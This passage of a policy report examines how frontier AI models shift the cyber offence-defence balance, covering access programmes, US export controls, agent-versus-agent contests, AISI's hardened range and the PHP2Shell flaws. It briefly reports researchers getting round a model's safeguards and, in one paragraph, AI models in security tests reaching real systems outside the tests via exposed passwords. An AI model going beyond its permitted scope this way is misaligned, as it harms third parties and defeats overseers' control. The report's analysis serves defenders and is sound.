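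The list would have helped Equifax find its forgotten application. Organisations can make all of these changes without a restricted model, so they can start without waiting for access. The changes take staff time, though, and the researchers warn that a wave of attacks could leave many organisations trying to hire the same few specialists. A large modernisation project may take years, far longer than any lead defenders might have.

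Murphy and Stone want governments to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligent security, and to set a minimum legal standard for security. This would make companies pay for harm that now falls on their customers. Small businesses may not know about the risk of a lawsuit or be able to afford better security, so they also propose subsidised security services and public investment in tools that speed up patching.

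### People and countries without access

Organisations outside the access programmes must rely on public models or on what their suppliers provide. In August, Anthropic extended Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product, which customers with an enterprise plan can use to scan code they own. This does not help a small company that buys all its software, because it has no code of its own to scan. Anthropic's fund for open-source security began with a small number of larger pilot grants, so most volunteer projects would not receive money directly at first.

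Independent researchers can still find important flaws without a restricted model, though losing access puts them at a disadvantage. VulnCheck counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people had found some of the same flaws. Attackers could therefore also find flaws that are still in Anthropic's queue.

Whole countries can lose access to a model at once. On 12 June 2026, after researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter requiring it to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Ten days before the letter, Anthropic had admitted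 more foreign organisations to Project Glasswing.

On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms had also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic as the supplier. Some had built the models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task.

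The interruption lasted less than three weeks for Fable users and probably had little effect on most patching schedules. Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned that it could happen again. They report that it was the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model already in use. The government had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. In October the law and national security publication Lawfare went further in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which described government control of model releases as licensing in practice.

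Woodward and Rogoyski liken a country that loses access to frontier AI models to a trailing-edge organisation. People attacking the country can still use open-weight models or open accounts under false names, while its defenders obey the restriction. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, so few other countries could train a replacement. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute and strong researchers, but no frontier developer of its own. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much.

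They recommend that governments keep copies of capable open-weight models and enough domestic computing power to run them. They estimate this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions to compete at the frontier. They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers and governments to negotiate guarantees of continued access. With an open-weight model, defenders would lose much of their head start but could still match attackers who used the same model.

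A fallback could also become harder to obtain. In July, after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies publicly argued that defenders need them. Woodward and Rogoyski prefer stored copies to a hosted service because a government could block the service.

The paper accepts that June may be an exception and that its argument relies heavily on one case. It also notes that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A country with little money would almost certainly gain more immediate protection by fixing these than by training its own model.

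### Protection through suppliers

Supporters of early access reply that organisations can benefit without having the model themselves. Anthropic argues that fixing widely used software reduces risk for everyone who relies on it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt agree that Glasswing and OpenAI's programme bring broad benefits because so many organisations use the partners' products. How much each organisation benefits depends on who must act after a supplier finds a flaw.

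| Where the flaw is | Who has to act | What the supplier's early access provides |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service or self-updating browser | The supplier | Protection with little or no work by the customer |
| Program on the organisation's own machines | The supplier, then the organisation | A patch that the organisation must install |
| Component inside another company's equipment | The component's maker, the equipment maker, then the organisation | A fix that may arrive late or never |
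| The organisation's own software | The organisation | No direct protection |

The reply is strongest for cloud services. Murphy and Stone note that cloud services get fixes much faster than software on customers' own machines, because the supplier applies the patches. A company with no security staff can benefit from its cloud provider's early access without knowing about it.

Equipment with many suppliers is harder to protect. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The fix was simple, and many web servers received it quickly. But makers of industrial controls and network equipment had to add it to their own products, test them and send out updates, which took weeks. Some products never received a fix because their makers had gone out of business.

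Searching popular products for flaws does little to protect software written for one organisation. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt give the example of software that the American government owns, which is outside Project Glasswing's scope. Only the government can take primary responsibility for finding and fixing flaws in that software. Many companies have a similar problem with programs that former employees wrote years ago.

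Security companies that build Mythos 5 into their products can reach some of the organisations that software makers cannot. But a hospital, for example, must already buy such a product or be able to afford one, and someone still has to act on its advice. Like patches, these products first help organisations that have active suppliers and staff.

Organisations that are slowest to install patches may still be worse off for a time, because attackers can study each new patch to find the flaw it fixes. Hospitals and utilities can't safely interrupt their systems for every update. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want AI developers, government laboratories and operators to build tools that use intelligence about current attacks to identify which flaws matter at a particular site. Where staff can't install a patch, the tools would recommend another way to protect the machine.

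## Who gains once attackers have comparable models

The defenders' head start ends when attackers can use a model as good as theirs. Both sides can then search the same software for vulnerabilities equally well, so any remaining advantage must come from differences between attack and defence.

### How extra effort shifts the balance

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides invest more. According to the summary in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, they found that extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. Comparable AI models should act like extra investment by both sides, because they let each side search more code for the same money.

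The result follows from two features of software. Attackers can use any flaw they find that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find them all. But a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough could plausibly find every one.

Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side independently has the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, which on average number

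usable flaws = 20 × p × (1 − p)

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker finds | Defender has fixed, of those | Attacker can use | Chance that attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 18 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 18% |

Raising p, each side's chance of finding a given flaw, from 10% to 50% gives the attacker almost three times as many usable flaws, because sides that search poorly mostly find different ones. As both sides improve further, more of the flaws the attacker finds are ones the defender has also found and fixed. At 90%, the attacker finds 18 of the 20 flaws but can use fewer than two.

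The last column may matter more to a defender, because an attacker may need only one flaw. As the defender's search goes from 50% to 90% complete, the number of usable flaws falls by almost two thirds, but the attacker still has an 85% chance of having a way in. That chance drops sharply only when the search is nearly complete.

The example assumes that both sides try equally hard. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender only 10%, the attacker can still use about 16. Murphy and Stone object to the theory mainly because of this assumption, since organisations that are slow to patch often don't respond to a growing threat. They also point out that some attacks need several exploits at once, and that a fix can introduce a new flaw.

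Different programs are probably at different points on this curve. The data-transfer library curl may be near the far end, because its lead maintainer judged that most of the Anthropic reports assessed by November did not describe real vulnerabilities. Across all software, the number of published flaws was still rising that month, with no sign that defenders were running out of flaws to find.

### New code and new flaws

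Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, analysed in 2025 how AI's benefits are split between attackers and defenders. As Murphy and Stone report, he expects AI to produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend" and perhaps to speed up the discovery of flaws. But AI may also help defenders design systems with fewer flaws. Lohn adds that security staff are scarce in every industry and that small organisations, including many that run critical infrastructure, lack money for defence.

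A simple calculation shows how these effects compete. Suppose each release of a program adds n new flaws, and that before shipping it the developer finds and removes a share f of all the flaws then in the code. After many releases, the number that reaches users settles at

remaining flaws = n × (1 − f) / f

The figures below are invented.

| Situation | New flaws per release | Share removed before each release | Flaws that reach users |
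|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| AI doubles the amount of new code | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| AI also improves the search | 20 | 80% | 5 |
| AI doubles the new code again | 40 | 80% | 10 |

A program that keeps growing will always have flaws, but a better search can keep the number low. The developer in the third row is safer than before AI despite writing twice as much code. In the last row, further growth has cancelled that gain. Mozilla's hope of eliminating serious flaws therefore depends on both how fast programmers add code and how well models search it.

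Testing code before release gives defenders an advantage that lasts even after attackers have comparable models, because attackers usually can't search code that its developer hasn't shared. Murphy and Stone mention a flaw that Google used AI to find in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. Murphy and Stone also expect the best-equipped companies to use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification.

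This advantage is smaller for open-source projects, whose developers often write new code in public, where attackers can read each change as soon as the developers do. Companies that keep their source code private keep the advantage longer, but models can analyse finished programs without the source.

### Mistakes cost defenders more

Attackers can also let AI agents act with less supervision. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this argument in September 2026, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An exploit either works or fails, so an attacker gets a clear signal of success, and an agent can keep trying until one works. Defenders often have no such signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder.

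Defenders also act on the systems they want to protect. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and makes the right decision 99% of the time, it makes ten mistakes. An attacker would have ten failed attempts, but a defender could have ten outages, caused perhaps by a patch that cuts off staff working from home or a firewall rule that blocks customers' orders. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh risky actions and answer for them, which slows defenders down.

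The NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact and predictability, the importance of the system, and whether staff can reverse the action. Chismon advises organisations to start with low-risk work, such as summarising reports about new threats. The agency is building a more ambitious system, Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon says nobody has yet worked out how to make independent defensive action safe enough.

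Some defenders can limit the damage from their own mistakes. A large software maker can test a patch on a copy of its system, release it to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks. A hospital that depends on one old server has fewer ways to limit the damage, so the risk of a faulty patch gives attackers a larger advantage over the hospital than over the software maker.

AI agents also don't need an undiscovered flaw to break into a system. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Most of them used basic means, such as exposed passwords. A company could patch all its software and still be open to that kind of attack.

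Attackers' apparent advantages had not produced a wave of attacks by the autumn. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but investigators had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, but that experts still hadn't observed a matching rise in exploitation.

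Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, nonetheless saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. He reasoned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a much larger scale. The rise may not have appeared yet because defenders are fixing the flaws that matter, attackers are slow to adopt new tools, or investigators have not yet noticed some of the attacks. Even before AI, attackers also had more flaws than they could use, so finding more would not immediately lead to more attacks.

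### A contest between AI agents

Researchers can set a model against itself to see whether it is better at attack or defence. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches on Hack The Box, a security training platform. The two lead researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested.

In each match, two teams had identical vulnerable machines. One agent on each team attacked the other team's machine while a second agent defended its own team's machine. All agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a public model from May 2025. The attacking agent received only the address of its target, while the defending agent had full control of the machine it protected. Teams had 15 minutes and earned points for breaking in and for keeping their own services running.

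The researchers compared attackers' success with three definitions of successful defence, each stricter than the last.

| Measure | Teams that succeeded, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: patched a flaw and kept services fully running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

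Defenders did significantly better than attackers under the loosest definition of success. Attackers had the higher success rate under the stricter definitions, but the difference could have been due to chance. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the results challenge the claim that AI favours attackers.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With only 46 teams, a rough calculation using the strictest definition gives a 95% range from defenders being 4 percentage points ahead to attackers being 30 points ahead. The contest showed no clear advantage for either side, but it could easily have missed a large one.

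The strictest measure also counts many harmless outcomes as failed defence. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines. Only seven of the other 33 count as complete defence, because in the remaining 26 cases the defender had patched nothing or some of its services had gone down. In one match, both teams were counted as failing to defend themselves, even though neither found a flaw or got into the other's machine and both kept their services running.

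Teams patched a flaw in 25 cases, but their services stayed fully available in only 11 of them. This drop fits Chismon's argument about the consequences of mistakes, though the patch was not always to blame for the disruption. One agent, for example, might have damaged the settings for remote logins while trying to secure them. Of the eleven matches that had a winner, only three were won by stealing the hidden text that proved a break-in. The other eight were won by the team that kept its services running better.

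Real networks differ from the contest in ways that could help either side. The defending agent had one machine to protect and knew that an attack had begun, whereas a company may have thousands of machines and no warning. A company must also test patches against software its staff and customers rely on. But it usually has more than 15 minutes to prepare, and its security team can look for an intruder for days after the break-in.

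The contest also gave each attacker only one target, whereas a criminal group can try many companies and exploit any it gets into. If each attempt succeeded 28% of the time, as in the contest, an attacker who tried ten similar companies would get into about three of them. Each company would still have a 72% chance of keeping the attacker out, so defence can look fairly successful from inside one organisation even when attackers do well overall.

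Claude Sonnet 4 was far weaker than the models of late 2026. Only one team in the contest gained full control of its opponent's machine. By December, the best models could take over an entire simulated network.

### An attack on a better-defended network

Defenders decide how to build their own networks, so they can make an intruder's work harder after the first break-in. AISI tested this advantage on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its security design.

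The network kept its corporate, management and research systems separate. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, software on the machines looked for malicious activity, and internal traffic was protected against tampering. AISI had not deliberately built in a route for the attack. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain control of the Windows machines in the research section.

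*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for the three OpenAI models, which AISI tested with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

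GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold out for much longer. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

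Good network design alone did not stop these models, but AISI's range lacked the security team that would normally respond to an attack, and it had no AI system to investigate alerts. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

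These simplifications make the range easier to attack than the best-defended real networks, though not necessarily easier than an average one. Real companies also misconfigure routers, and most have old software and forgotten accounts, which Zero Energy did not. But they often use cloud services that the range lacked, so the results don't transfer directly. Zorz also reports that AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human help could have improved the models' performance.

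A response team can make a great difference after a break-in. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks in which CISA specialists gained initial access to two real organisations. One, a water facility, quickly isolated the intruders and stopped them from going further, while the other, a government organisation, failed to act on its security alerts. Two cases can't show how often defenders succeed, but Zero Energy could not have distinguished between these organisations.

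At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, a security team would have about 15 hours to notice and stop the attack. Its fastest run was short enough to finish overnight, when many small organisations have nobody watching their networks.

The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day as AISI's results. According to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news report by the IT company KBY Technologies, the agency said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into "any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It was most concerned about organisations that fall short of official security standards. It expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, but detection helps only organisations that respond in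 time.

The NCSC's first priority is to reduce what attackers can reach. It wants organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet and to patch the rest within hours rather than days. It also wants them to replace or remove internet-facing systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor. It acknowledges that little of this advice is new, but says any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

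Ordinary attackers did not yet have a freely available model known to match these results, but the NCSC and AISI both expect open-weight models to do so during 2027.

Defenders could run the same kind of model against their own networks, both before then and afterwards. At $168 a run, a company could test its network repeatedly and close each route the model found. Attackers would then have to find a route that the company's tests had missed, as in the example with 20 flaws. But the company would need a model that doesn't refuse this work, and OpenAI reserves the less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra for organisations with its higher level of vetted access. If open-weight models reach the same level first, a company without that access would face attackers who can use such models without anyone's approval.

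### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An emergency in October 2026 gave some evidence of how attackers and defenders behave when both know about the same dangerous flaw, which tests can't show. Two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, affected PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use.

Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Security researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working exploits and reported their findings to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the software. According to The Next Web, audits with models from OpenAI and Google had led to the reports. Ferreira (2026) confirms in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known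 two years ago* that a small group of maintainers already knew about the problem.

In this case, AI helped most with turning a known bug into a usable exploit. Maintainers had reasonably given the bug low priority because it seemed harmless. Better models make such judgements less reliable, because an attacker could search old bug reports and find a way to exploit a bug that experts had dismissed. Defenders can search the same reports, but they then have to fix many more bugs.

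Word of the flaws leaked early. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that warnings filled the news and social media when the PHP Foundation released emergency patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install them.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that observers saw the first exploitation attempts on 17 October, four days before the patches were released. Large-scale activity began soon after the release. Many servers also ran outdated versions of PHP, which are usually harder to update quickly.

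By 26 October, the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests attempting to exploit the flaws, from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* distinguishes these attempts from successful attacks. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers set up to attract attackers. But the researcher had deliberately configured the servers to favour the exploit, so the break-ins didn't show that it would work reliably elsewhere.

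Early reports of victims were also uncertain. Palo Alto Networks' research team withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in. As of the afternoon of 26 October, SC Media UK knew of no widespread exploitation and no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation.

The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that a group with suspected links to China used AI to help build its exploit and took full control of 25 servers. The group also tried to reach the system that manages users' accounts in a network affiliated with the US government. Attackers with AI therefore turned the flaws into a serious intrusion, although the mass attacks that many people expected did not follow.

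Quick patching by administrators could explain this outcome, as could the difficulty of making an exploit that worked on many different servers. That difficulty was probably temporary. The head of Trail of Bits, a security company, said the company's unpublished exploit worked on ordinary servers with standard protections. One skilled team had apparently solved the problem within days of the patch, so others might do so later.

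Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Intruders who want information have good reason to avoid detection, and they can keep their access after the owner installs the patch. An early count of known victims would miss these attacks. One security executive told SC Media UK to expect new ways of exploiting the flaws to keep appearing for many months.

Arghire (2026) reported on 23 November, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, that another flaw in PHP had reopened the same route of attack. Administrators who had rushed to install the October patches had a new flaw to deal with a month later.

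Whittaker wrote in late October that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". Irei asked in December whether the security industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. The small number of known victims can't settle this, because it could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the emergency response worked. Nobody can know what would have happened if administrators had waited for their usual maintenance dates.

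PHP2Shell shows that defenders can avoid the worst outcome even when attackers also have a capable model. But these two flaws received far more attention than most. CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI urged organisations to patch immediately, and security companies around the world worked on the same problem. Defenders could not repeat that effort for each of the more than 17,000 flaws published in November.

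A single emergency is also weak evidence of how the next one will end. Even if one in three flaws of this kind led to mass attacks, there would be a two-in-three chance that the first did not. A series of similar cases would be much better evidence, especially if researchers recorded how quickly servers received each patch and kept looking for intrusions months afterwards.
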